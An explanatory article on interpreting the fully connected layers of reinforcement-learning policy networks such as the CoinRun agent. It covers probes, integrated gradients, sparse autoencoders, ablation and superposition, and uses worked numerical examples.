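# Interpreting the fully connected layers of a reinforcement-learning policy network

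## The layers of a game-playing policy network

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action and sometimes receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. An agent that plays a video game by seeing only the screen is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random, and training changes them slightly with each batch of play. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and a policy network is a neural network that computes this rule.

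Interpretability research tries to find out what a policy network has learned by studying its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given observation. In game-playing agents, this research has made the most progress on the convolutional layers, which come first and preserve the spatial layout of the image. One or more fully connected, or dense, layers then turn the processed image into a decision. Researchers know much less about the dense layers, even though every action depends on them and they hold most of the weights in many agents.

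CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game, is a good example for showing how the layers work together. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, each level has a single coin at the end, colliding with an obstacle kills the agent, and the only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level also ends after 1,000 time steps. The game generates its levels at random, so memorised routes are useless on new levels.

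The CoinRun agent from Hilton and colleagues (2020) has a network small enough to follow number by number. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a University of Cape Town master's thesis that reused the network's design for an agent that plays Heist, a maze game with keys and locks.

### From picture to action

The CoinRun agent receives one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue intensity, so the input is 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. The agent has no memory of earlier frames, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner of the image, whose shades of grey give the agent's horizontal and vertical speed.

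The first layer is a convolution with 16 kernels, each a block of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. The network places a kernel over a 7 × 7 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number under it, and adds the products and a constant, the bias, to get one output number. It repeats this across the whole image with the same weights, moving the kernel one pixel at a time. The outputs form a 64 × 64 grid called a channel, so the 16 kernels produce 16 channels. One channel might come to respond to a certain edge and another to a certain colour, and high values in a channel show where its pattern appears in the image.

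A rectified linear unit (ReLU) follows the convolution. It replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, a single layer could replace the whole stack, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Next, a pooling step shrinks the grid by replacing each 2 × 2 block of numbers with one number computed from their squares. Four more convolutions follow, with three more pooling steps between and after them. Each convolution has 32 kernels that are 5 positions wide and high and span all the channels of the layer below. As the grids shrink, each number in them depends on a larger region of the original image. In the third convolutional layer, where researchers found channels that detect coins, enemies and buzzsaws, this region is 24 pixels across. In the fifth it is 78 pixels across, which is wider than the image,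 so a number near the middle of that grid can depend on anything on the screen.

At the end, 32 channels of 4 × 4 numbers remain. Flattening turns these into one list of 512 numbers. The list keeps every value, but the layers that follow receive no indication that number 37 and number 69 came from neighbouring places in the picture, or from the same channel.

The list of 512 numbers goes into a dense layer of 256 units. Stanford's course notes on convolutional networks define a dense layer as one in which each unit connects to every number in the previous layer, so each unit here has 512 weights. The unit multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products and its bias, applies a ReLU and passes on the result. A second dense layer, of 512 units, does the same with the 256 results.

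The last layer is dense too, with 10 units and no ReLU. Nine of them form the policy head. Each gives a score, or logit, for one button press: left, right, up, down, the two upward diagonals, and three buttons that do nothing in CoinRun. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all nine:

p(action i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

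An action whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely, regardless of the other seven logits, and adding the same amount to all nine logits does not change the probabilities. The agent samples its action from these probabilities rather than always taking the most likely one.

The tenth unit is the value head. It estimates future reward, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each step of delay. Because the coin is the only source of reward, the value amounts to the probability of finishing the level, discounted for the time it will take. If the coin is worth 1, an agent certain to reach it in 100 steps should have a value of about 0.90. The two heads take the same 512 activations as input and differ only in how they weight them.

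### Training two heads through shared layers

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trained this agent and many others like it. The current network plays for a while, and the algorithm records the agent's observations, actions and rewards. For each recorded step it computes an advantage A, which measures how much better things went after the action than the value head had predicted. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy's objective as the average over recorded steps of min(r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), where r is the probability the updated network gives to the recorded action divided by the probability the old network gave it. Training increases this average, so actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The clip removes any further gain once r has moved more than a small amount ε from 1 in the favoured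 direction, which discourages large policy changes from a single batch of play. A second term penalises the squared gap between the value head's estimate and the return that followed. The algorithm then works backwards through the network to compute how each weight should change. The policy term alone determines the changes to the policy head's own weights, and the value term alone determines those to the value head's, while the sum of the two determines the changes in every layer beneath.

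Real implementations add many details to this outline, and *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes 37 of them for one algorithm. Implementations also differ in whether the policy and value function share layers. The documentation for DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, describes a general model with a separate encoder for each, but notes that people often use a single encoder for both when the input is an image. This choice affects how we can interpret a dense layer. A unit in a shared layer may exist because it helps choose actions, predict reward, or both, and we can't tell which from its activations alone.

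### Where the weights are

| Layer | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1, 7 × 7 | 64 × 64 × 16 | 2,352 |
| Pooling | 32 × 32 × 16 | 0 |
| Convolution 2, 5 × 5 | 32 × 32 × 32 | 12,800 |
| Convolution 3, 5 × 5 | 32 × 32 × 32 | 25,600 |
| Pooling | 16 × 16 × 32 | 0 |
| Convolution 4, 5 × 5 | 16 × 16 × 32 | 25,600 |
| Pooling | 8 × 8 × 32 | 0 |
| Convolution 5, 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 × 32 | 25,600 |
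| Pooling, then flattening | 512 | 0 |
| Dense 1 | 256 | 131,072 |
| Dense 2 | 512 | 131,072 |
| Policy and value heads | 9 + 1 | 5,120 |

The output sizes in the table assume that each convolution keeps the grid the same size by using padding, a border of zeros around the input that lets the kernel fit at the edges. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, an input N wide, with a kernel F wide and a border P wide, gives an output (N − F + 2P)/stride + 1 wide, where the stride is the number of positions the kernel moves at a time. A 5 × 5 kernel with a border of 2 and a stride of 1 therefore keeps a 32 × 32 grid at 32 × 32. The published list of layers for the CoinRun network does not mention padding, but the network needs it. Without padding, the width would fall from 64 to 58, 29, 25, 21, 10, 6 and then 3, and the 5 × 5 kernel of the fifth convolution would not fit in the 3 × 3 grid.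 Public code for the IMPALA network, the common design from which the CoinRun designers started, pads every convolution to keep the size the same. The CoinRun network very likely does too, which would make the last grid 4 × 4, as the table shows.

The five convolutions have 91,952 weights in total, and the dense layers have 267,264, which is 74% of the network's weights. (Including the 922 biases doesn't change this percentage.) Each weight in the first convolution is used at 4,096 positions per image, while each dense weight is used only once. The convolutions therefore perform about 57 million multiplications per image, and the dense layers perform 267,264, less than half a percent of the total. Although the dense layers take little computation to run, they are hard to explain, for reasons that go beyond the number of weights.

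The standard IMPALA network has an even larger share of its parameters in one layer. Trumpp and colleagues count 626,256 parameters (weights and biases) for a 64 × 64 image, with 83.76% of them in the single dense layer after flattening. The fifteen convolutional layers and both heads contain the rest. The dense layer is this large mostly because the flattened list is long. IMPALA pools three times, where the CoinRun network pools four times, so it ends with 8 × 8 grids and a list of 2,048 numbers, and each of the 256 dense units has a weight for every number in the list.

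A layer that holds a large share of the weights need not hold a large share of what the agent has learned. Trumpp and colleagues began studying this after a programming mistake. While testing a method that removes weights during training, they cut only this dense layer, down to a tiny fraction of its size, and the agent still played well. They then averaged each channel into a single number instead of flattening, which reduced the dense layer's share of the parameters from 72.75% to 4.06% in a network with twice the usual number of channels. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, their largest network of this kind scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters. Much of the standard dense layer therefore seems to be a by-product of flattening. This may not be true of the CoinRun network, whose designers deliberately used fewer convolutional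 layers and more dense ones to leave room for non-visual processing. They also removed the skip connections that let information bypass layers in IMPALA, so everything that reaches the heads has gone through both hidden dense layers.

### Tools for reading a layer

Most work on interpreting these agents is post hoc, which *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* defines as explaining a model's behaviour without altering the model to make the explanation easier. Researchers mostly use five tools, only some of which can show that an activation has any effect.

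A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input and predicts a fact about the game, such as which key the agent needs next. The researcher records activations for many observations, labels each with the correct answer, fits the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the fact. This shows only correlation, because later layers may not use the fact, or the probe may be detecting something else that tends to occur with it. Low accuracy can also mislead. In *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a probe on the whole first convolutional layer of the Heist agent identified the current target 20% of the time, about as often as guessing would, although five single channels in that layer each detected the blue key with over 90% accuracy. A layer that early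 has tens of thousands of activations, which makes it hard to fit a probe to all of them at once.

Attribution divides one output, such as the value or the logit for "jump", among the activations that produced it. For the last layer this is exact and easy, because a logit is a sum of weights times activations plus a bias, and each product is that activation's share. Activations in earlier layers pass through ReLUs before they reach the output, and a common method for these layers is integrated gradients. It scales all of a layer's activations up from zero to their actual values, averages the output's sensitivity to each one along the way, and multiplies that average by the activation. The shares then add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with the whole layer set to zero. Since attribution follows the network's own computation, it gives better evidence than a probe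 does that an activation matters to the output. But it doesn't test how the agent plays when activations are changed, and a starting point other than zero can give different shares. An attribution is therefore best treated as a prediction about cause that still needs an experiment to check it.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to address polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. Its training penalises both inaccurate rewriting and the use of many features at once, in the hope that each feature will come to represent one thing. The Heist project used four times as many features as the layer had channels. When the rewritten activations replaced the originals in the last convolutional layer, the agent kept 99.6% of its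 performance, so little important information was lost. Accurate rewriting does not make the features meaningful, though. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the observations that activate it most, which again shows only correlation. To learn whether the agent uses the feature, they have to switch it off or force it on.

Ablation is the simplest way to test whether part of a network causes a behavior. The researcher sets chosen activations or weights to zero, lets the agent play, and measures what changes. If the agent now runs into buzzsaws but otherwise plays as before, the ablated part was involved in avoiding them. However, an activation may never be zero in normal play, so the later layers could be failing because their input is unusual rather than because information is missing. Some researchers therefore substitute the activation's average value. If nothing changes, the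 ablated part may still matter, because another part of the network can carry the same information.

Activation patching also tests causation, but more precisely. The researcher runs the network on two observations that differ in one respect, such as the same maze with the goal on the left or right, and copies some activations from one run into the other. If the chosen action switches too, the copied activations carry the information that decides it. A looser version sets activations to values the researcher picks. In the Heist agent, setting the later convolutional layers' activations to zero over parts of the maze kept the agent out of those parts in every test, even though the way was open. Setting one channel to a chosen value at a single spot could also send the agent towards a particular key, but most successes needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of what the channel reaches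 in ordinary play. Those patches show how the later layers would react to such a signal, but not whether the agent ever produces it.

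## Why a dense layer is harder to read than a convolutional one

Dense layers do the same kind of arithmetic as convolutional layers, but researchers find them much harder to read, for several possible reasons. Dense units have no position and share no weights, and each receives input from the whole scene. One unit may also serve several functions, and the ReLUs make the calculation change from frame to frame. These explanations vary considerably in strength, and some apply equally to convolutional layers.

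### Convolution as a restricted dense layer

Take a line of four positions with one number at each, x₁ to x₄, and a kernel of three weights, a, b and c. With a border of zeros, the convolution's second output is y₂ = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃, and the other outputs follow the same pattern. The whole operation is a matrix:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | b | c | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | a | b | c | 0 |
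| y₃ | 0 | a | b | c |
| y₄ | 0 | 0 | a | b |

A dense layer from four numbers to four numbers has a matrix of the same size, but training can set all 16 entries independently. The convolution forces six of them to be zero and fills the other ten with copies of three numbers. So a convolution is a dense layer in which weights between distant positions are zero and weights between positions with the same offset are equal. In the CoinRun network, the matrix for the first convolution would have 65,536 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 805 million entries. Roughly 99% of these would be zero, and copies of the 2,352 kernel weights would fill the other 9.1 million.

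Conversely, the first dense layer is a convolution with 256 kernels, each as large as the whole 4 × 4 grid. Each kernel fits in only one position, so the layer doesn't reuse its weights at different positions as a smaller convolution would.

A convolutional channel gives a researcher much more evidence about its function than a dense unit does, because it applies the same weights at many positions. A channel in the fifth convolution computes 64 numbers per frame with the same 800 weights, so 1,000 frames provide 64,000 examples of one function. If the channel responds to coins in one place, it should respond to them elsewhere too, except near the edges of the picture. A dense unit computes only one number per frame. It has separate weights for a coin at the top left and a coin at the top right, and a researcher has to check each one. Some of these weights may be meaningless. Training changes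 a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so if a channel is zero at some position in every training frame, the weight for that position keeps its random starting value (unless the training method also shrinks all weights). Such a weight has no effect until someone moves the coin to a place where it never appeared in training.

### Units without a position

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied an IMPALA network that steers a mouse through mazes. They give the usual reason for preferring convolutional layers, which is that the outputs of these layers are transformed versions of the input image. A researcher can overlay a channel on the frame and see which objects line up with its high values. In the maze agent's first layer, this was enough to show that channels responded to walls, paths and corners.

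A dense unit outputs a single number that isn't tied to a position in the frame. The unit's index in the layer carries no information either, because swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's behaviour. Convolutional channels can be swapped in the same way, but the positions within a channel can't, because the next convolution combines each position with those around it.

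*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju et al., 2017) made an early version of this argument. It introduced a method for colouring the parts of an image that contribute to a classifier's answer, and applied it to the last convolutional layer on the grounds that dense layers lose spatial information. Dense layers do lose the grid layout, but position can survive as a pattern across many activations. *The world inside neural networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes image models in which the spatial arrangement of objects reappears as geometric structure in activation space. Some loss is unavoidable in the CoinRun network, since 256 weighted sums cannot preserve 512 independent numbers, but the lost information need not include the positions that matter for play.

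Probe results from another maze agent show how easy this is to misjudge. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) studied an agent with bilinear layers, which multiply two weighted sums together instead of applying a ReLU. They trained linear probes to detect cheese at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without, and scored them by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of real cases found. Probes on the outputs of the residual blocks (convolutional blocks with skip connections) scored between 99 and 100. The probe on the dense layer scored 68, the one on the logits 81, and the one on the value 3.

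A score of 68 is barely better than the 67 that answering "yes" every time would get. The logits are weighted sums of the dense activations, so any linear classifier on the logits is also a linear classifier on the dense layer. A probe on the dense layer could therefore, in principle, have scored at least 81. It probably scored lower more because the probe was hard to fit than because the information was missing. Several convolutions inside the residual blocks also scored badly, between 0 and 69, presumably because the skip connections carried the cheese's position around them.

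### A unit worked out by hand

A small invented example shows what a researcher can still recover from a dense unit. Suppose a coin and an agent each stand somewhere on a line of positions 1 to 4. One channel marks the coin's position with a 1 and has zeros elsewhere, and another channel does the same for the agent. Flattening gives a list of eight numbers. Let a dense unit have weight p for a coin at position p and weight −p for an agent at position p. Its output is then

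coin position − agent position

With the coin at 4 and the agent at 2, the output is 2. A positive output means the coin is to the right, so the policy head can give this unit a positive weight for "right". A ReLU turns negative outputs into zero, and a second unit with the signs reversed can handle coins to the left.

The activation alone does not determine the position of either object, because a coin at 3 and an agent at 1 also produce an activation of 2. A probe for the coin's position would fail on this unit, although the unit computes exactly what the agent needs.

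The weights are more informative, provided the researcher knows how the program ordered the list. If it flattened one position at a time, they appear as 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, 4, −4, which looks like an alternating pattern. Once they are sorted back into two grids, the coin weights rise from 1 to 4 and the agent weights fall from −1 to −4, and the function is easy to see. When there is exactly one coin and one agent, only the slopes matter. Coin weights of 11 to 14 with agent weights of −11 to −14 would then give the same outputs, so a large weight at one position proves little by itself.

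Now give the same unit a second function by adding a channel for enemies and a weight of 3 for an enemy at any position. These are its outputs after the ReLU:

| Coin | Agent | Enemy present | Original unit | Unit with second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | no | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | no | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | yes | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 3 | 6 |

An output of 2 can now mean either that the coin is to the right or that it is one step to the left and an enemy is somewhere on the line. The common practice of naming a unit after the observations that activate it most would also mislead. The unit reaches its highest output, 6, only when there is both a distant coin and an enemy, so a researcher might conclude that it detects that combination, when it only adds two separate contributions. Ablating the unit would remove both functions, so the change in play would not show which one mattered.

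The weights are still readable in this case, as two ramps and a flat grid, because the two functions use different channels. They would be ambiguous if both functions used the coin channel. For example, if the second function added 2 whenever the coin was at position 2, the coin weights would become 1, 4, 3, 4. These could be a ramp plus a bump at position 2, or a constant 4 with reductions of 3 and 1 at positions 1 and 3. To tell which, a researcher would have to look at what the next layer does with the output.

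A layer as a whole may be unambiguous even when one of its units mixes two signals, because the next layer can use other units to separate them. For example, if another unit outputs 1 when an enemy is present, a later unit can subtract three times that output from the mixed signal to recover the coin's direction.

This method is much harder to apply to real layers. Each unit in the CoinRun network's first dense layer has 32 grids of weights, one per input channel, so reading them requires knowing what all 32 channels represent. Each grid has only 4 × 4 positions, so one weight covers a large part of the screen. The method doesn't work at all in the second dense layer, because its inputs are 256 units that have no spatial arrangement.

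### Taking in the whole scene

A dense unit receives input from every part of the picture, so its output can depend on many objects at once. A coin, an agent and an enemy with 16 possible positions each can form 4,096 scenes. Before the ReLU, a unit in the first dense layer only computes a sum, so 48 numbers (one for each object at each position) would describe it fully if each object had a channel that responded only to it. The ReLU lets the unit respond to combinations of objects. For example, a unit with weights of 1 for a coin and 1 for an enemy, and a bias of −1, is active only when both are present. A second dense layer can then combine the outputs of such units.

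This difference between dense and convolutional layers is larger in some networks than in others. In the CoinRun agent's fifth convolution, an activation near the middle of the grid already depends on the entire image. The dense layer differs from that convolution mainly in having separate weights for every absolute position, which makes the ramps possible.

### Exact linear maps that change with the scene

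For any one frame, the ReLUs in the dense layers are each either on, passing their input unchanged, or off, giving zero. Write x for the flattened list, W₁, W₂ and W₃ for the weight matrices of the two dense layers and the heads, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for their biases. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The ten outputs are then

z = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = A·x + c

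where A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and c collects the terms with biases. This is exact. The row of A for "jump" holds 512 numbers that a researcher can reshape into 32 small grids, and they show how strongly each value in the last convolutional layer raises or lowers that logit in this frame.

But D₁ and D₂ depend on x, so A changes whenever a unit switches on or off. In the coin example, suppose one unit computes coin − agent and feeds the "right" logit, while another computes agent − coin and feeds the "left" logit. When the coin is on the right, the map for "right" has two ramps and the map for "left" is zero everywhere. When the coin is on the left, the reverse holds, so an explanation that was exact for a frame with the coin on the right is now wrong. Some of this switching makes no difference to behaviour, because the "right" logit minus the "left" logit equals coin − agent in both cases, and the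 softmax uses only that difference.

The CoinRun network has 768 ReLUs in its dense layers, which allows at most 2⁷⁶⁸ on/off patterns. Actual play must use only a tiny fraction of them. Interpretation depends on whether frames that call for the same decision also have similar maps. If A is much the same whenever the agent jumps over a buzzsaw, a researcher has found something like a rule, but if A differs each time, the researcher has only separate explanations of separate frames. Integrated gradients, the attribution method that scales activations up from zero, averages over the maps along that path, so its result need not match the map for any real frame.

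This is a weak argument that dense layers are harder to read than convolutional ones. The five convolutional layers apply a ReLU to 141,312 numbers per frame, almost 200 times as many as the dense layers do, and the pooling steps between them use squares, so those steps are not even piecewise linear. ReLUs switching on and off cause less trouble in a convolutional layer because a researcher can see where in the picture it happens.

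### Mixed neurons and superposition

The unit, or neuron, that responded to coins and enemies was a simple polysemantic neuron. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used it to argue that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

The usual explanation for such neurons was superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) tried to explain why neurons sometimes match clean features and sometimes do not, and noted that clean neurons seemed rare in large language models. Two activations that can be negative are enough to show how superposition could work. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle.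 Each feature is read by multiplying the activations by its direction and adding the products. When one feature is present, it gives 1 and the other two give −½, which a ReLU sets to 0. Three features therefore fit into two numbers as long as only one is present at a time. If two are present together, each reads as ½ instead of 1. This arrangement causes few errors when features rarely occur together and many when they often do. It seems poorly suited to a game that regularly shows the agent, a coin and several enemies at once, at least for features as common as these.

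A neuron can also respond to several features without any superposition, as Neel Nanda notes in his glossary, quoted in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. If one neuron computes coin + enemy and another computes coin − enemy, both respond to both objects, but there are only two features for two neurons, and half the sum of their outputs recovers the coin. A change of coordinates is enough to separate features mixed in this way, whereas superposition calls for something like a sparse autoencoder, which has more directions than the layer has neurons.

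Neither problem is unique to dense layers. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early convolutional layers of InceptionV1. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts and found curve detectors that individual neurons had not revealed. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in every layer of the image classifier AlexNet, and argues that the principal components explain the network better. A layer's design can also make it easier to interpret while its connections stay dense. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, replacing the activation function in a language model raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis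 from 35% to 60%, though it may have hidden other features further.

### Depth as a rival explanation

Dense layers almost always come last, so it is hard to tell whether their density or their position makes them difficult to read. Trim and Grayston report that the maze agent's channels became significantly harder to interpret in the second block and harder still further on, even though all of those layers are convolutional. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, Nanda suggests dividing a network into sensory neurons that process raw input, an analysis stage, and motor neurons that turn its conclusions into actions, but warns that the stages may overlap within a layer. On this division, early convolutions detect things people can name, such as coins and walls, while a late layer might represent "safe to jump if moving fast enough", which has no obvious visual form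 in any architecture.

The late layers of InceptionV1 are the best evidence that depth alone can make a layer hard to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls that researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last of these layers. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. So late layers can be unreadable without being dense, and at least some of the difficulty comes from design choices. If the diversity hypothesis is right, and readable features arise only where the training levels are varied enough, then too little variety would also make late layers harder to read, whether they are dense or convolutional.

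One could separate the effects of depth and density by training two agents with identical layers up to the last grid. One agent would flatten the grid into a dense layer, while the other would apply a convolution of similar size and average each channel only at the end. If people found the two layers equally hard to read, density would explain little of the difficulty. The coin example gives some reason to expect a difference, because a dense layer's structure gives it neither positions nor shared weights, however simple the function it computes. The objection about depth does not undermine that part of the argument, but the claim that dense layers are unreadable because they mix concepts lacks the same support.

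### The 2026 dispute over mixed neurons

Cammarata's essay challenged the idea that neurons mix features arbitrarily. It reinterprets InceptionV1's cat and car neuron as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixing arises when a neuron comes to detect features related to its original one during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself".

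The essay's main numbers come from language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these "poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. An older project found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two numbers are not comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. It reports that the 1.7% came from the language model GPT-2 XL, and that Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning.

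Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that a partial account of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete one. Cammarata and four colleagues made a more cautious claim in a technical companion to the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model had a single role or one dominant role, but they state that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

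That last result may not mean there is little to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token (a word or piece of a word), allowing the same rise in error in each. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

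Other groups reached similar conclusions about neurons using different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron seems mixed when judged by its inputs, because it is active for both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel, but it contributes the name John in both cases.

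### From language models to policy networks

These findings concern neurons in dense layers, so they weaken the view that such layers must mix concepts arbitrarily. But a language model applies the same dense weights to every token, which in effect makes the layer a convolution with a kernel one token wide. Each neuron produces one activation per token, and a researcher can overlay these activations on the text like a channel on an image. The CoinRun agent's dense layers run once per frame and produce no comparable map, so good results on language-model neurons do not solve the problems of position and unshared weights.

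Size may also affect readability. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts but did not combine unrelated ones. A policy layer of 256 units might behave the same way, but this is a guess that an audit would need to test.

In a few respects, a policy network's dense layers should be easier to study than its convolutional ones. The CoinRun agent's two dense layers have 768 units in total, while its first convolution alone has 65,536 activations. (Counting channels instead reverses the comparison, because the five convolutions have only 144.) The effect of a unit in the second dense layer, which is the last hidden layer, is also easier to state than that of any convolutional channel. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026)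 describe a language-model neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to a running sum that later layers process. A unit in the agent's second dense layer adds its activation times a fixed weight directly to each output, with nine weights for the actions and one for the value. If its activation is 2 and its weights are 0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left", it raises the "right" logit by 1 and lowers the "left" logit by 1, which makes "right" about 7.4 times as likely relative to "left" as it would otherwise be.

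A unit's output weights show which actions it favours, but not why. A unit that favours jumping might respond to gaps, enemies and buzzsaws, and with only nine actions to choose from, its output weights would look the same whichever of these it responded to. Shone and Dunlap's test would count it as having one function. To find out which obstacle made the agent jump, a researcher has to trace the unit's 256 incoming weights back to the first dense layer, and from there to the grids.

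## CoinRun: explaining the value estimate without opening the dense layers

Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied their CoinRun agent's value estimate without tracing the weights of any dense unit. They measured how much each activation in layer 2b, the third of the network's five convolutional layers, contributed to the estimate. Both hidden dense layers come after layer 2b, so every measurement includes their effect but doesn't show what those layers compute.

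### Integrated gradients from a hidden layer

The value estimate for an image x is V(x) = F(A(x)). A is the network up to and including layer 2b, and it outputs 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 activations. F is the rest of the network: two more convolutions, three pooling steps, both hidden dense layers and the value head.

To apply integrated gradients here, let a = A(x), and scale all the activations together by a factor α that runs from 0 to 1. The chain rule gives

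d/dα F(αa) = Σᵢ aᵢ · ∂ᵢF(αa)

where ∂ᵢF(αa), a partial derivative, is the sensitivity of F to activation i at the point αa. Integrating from α = 0 to α = 1 turns the left side into F(a) − F(0), and F(a) is V(x), so

V(x) − F(0) = Σᵢ aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(αa) dα

Each term on the right is one activation's attribution, and together they add up exactly to the value minus F(0).

Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and 1, and F is ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), which gives 2. As α increases from 0 to 1, scaling both activations, the ReLU stays off until α reaches 1/3. After that, F has a sensitivity of 1 to each activation. The average sensitivity is therefore 2/3, so the attributions are 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2. Using only the sensitivity at the actual activations would give 2 and 1, which add up to 3. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral by averaging the sensitivity at ten points, α = 0.1,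 0.2, ..., 1. In this example that gives 1.4 and 0.7, which add up to 2.1, slightly too much.

F(0) is the value the network would output if all of layer 2b's activations were zero. The researchers found that it has the same order of magnitude as the average value, so the attributions roughly explain why the network values a frame more or less than usual. They describe positive attributions as good news and negative ones as bad news.

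The attributions depend only on which function F is, and not on how the layers inside it compute that function. Even F itself remains largely unknown, because a single frame reveals it along only one line. Here are two invented ways in which the later layers could combine a coin signal and an end-wall signal, with the attributions to coin and wall in brackets:

| Coin | End wall | ½·coin + ½·wall | ReLU(coin + wall − 1) |
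|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (½ and ½) | 1 (½ and ½) |
| 1 | 0 | ½ (½ and 0) | 0 (0 and 0) |
| 0 | 1 | ½ (0 and ½) | 0 (0 and 0) |

When a coin and a long wall are both present, the two functions produce the same value and the same attributions. But only one of them assigns any value to a coin on its own. Frames that would distinguish them are rare because ordinary CoinRun levels have both the coin and a long wall at the end.

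### Grouping channels by matrix factorization

An attribution for each of 32,768 activations is too much to look at, so the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to compress the 32 channels into a few directions. NMF approximates a table M with no negative entries as a product W·H of two smaller non-negative tables. Here, M has a column for each channel and a row for each grid position in each image. Each row of H is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, and W records how strongly each direction is present at each position. For example, three positions with channel values (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0) need only two directions, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0). The first direction groups channels 1 and 3 because they always rise together.

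The researchers applied NMF to the attributions rather than the activations, because a channel can respond strongly to something that has no effect on the value. Attributions can be negative, so they put the positive and negative parts into separate rows. Most of the resulting directions were close to single channels.

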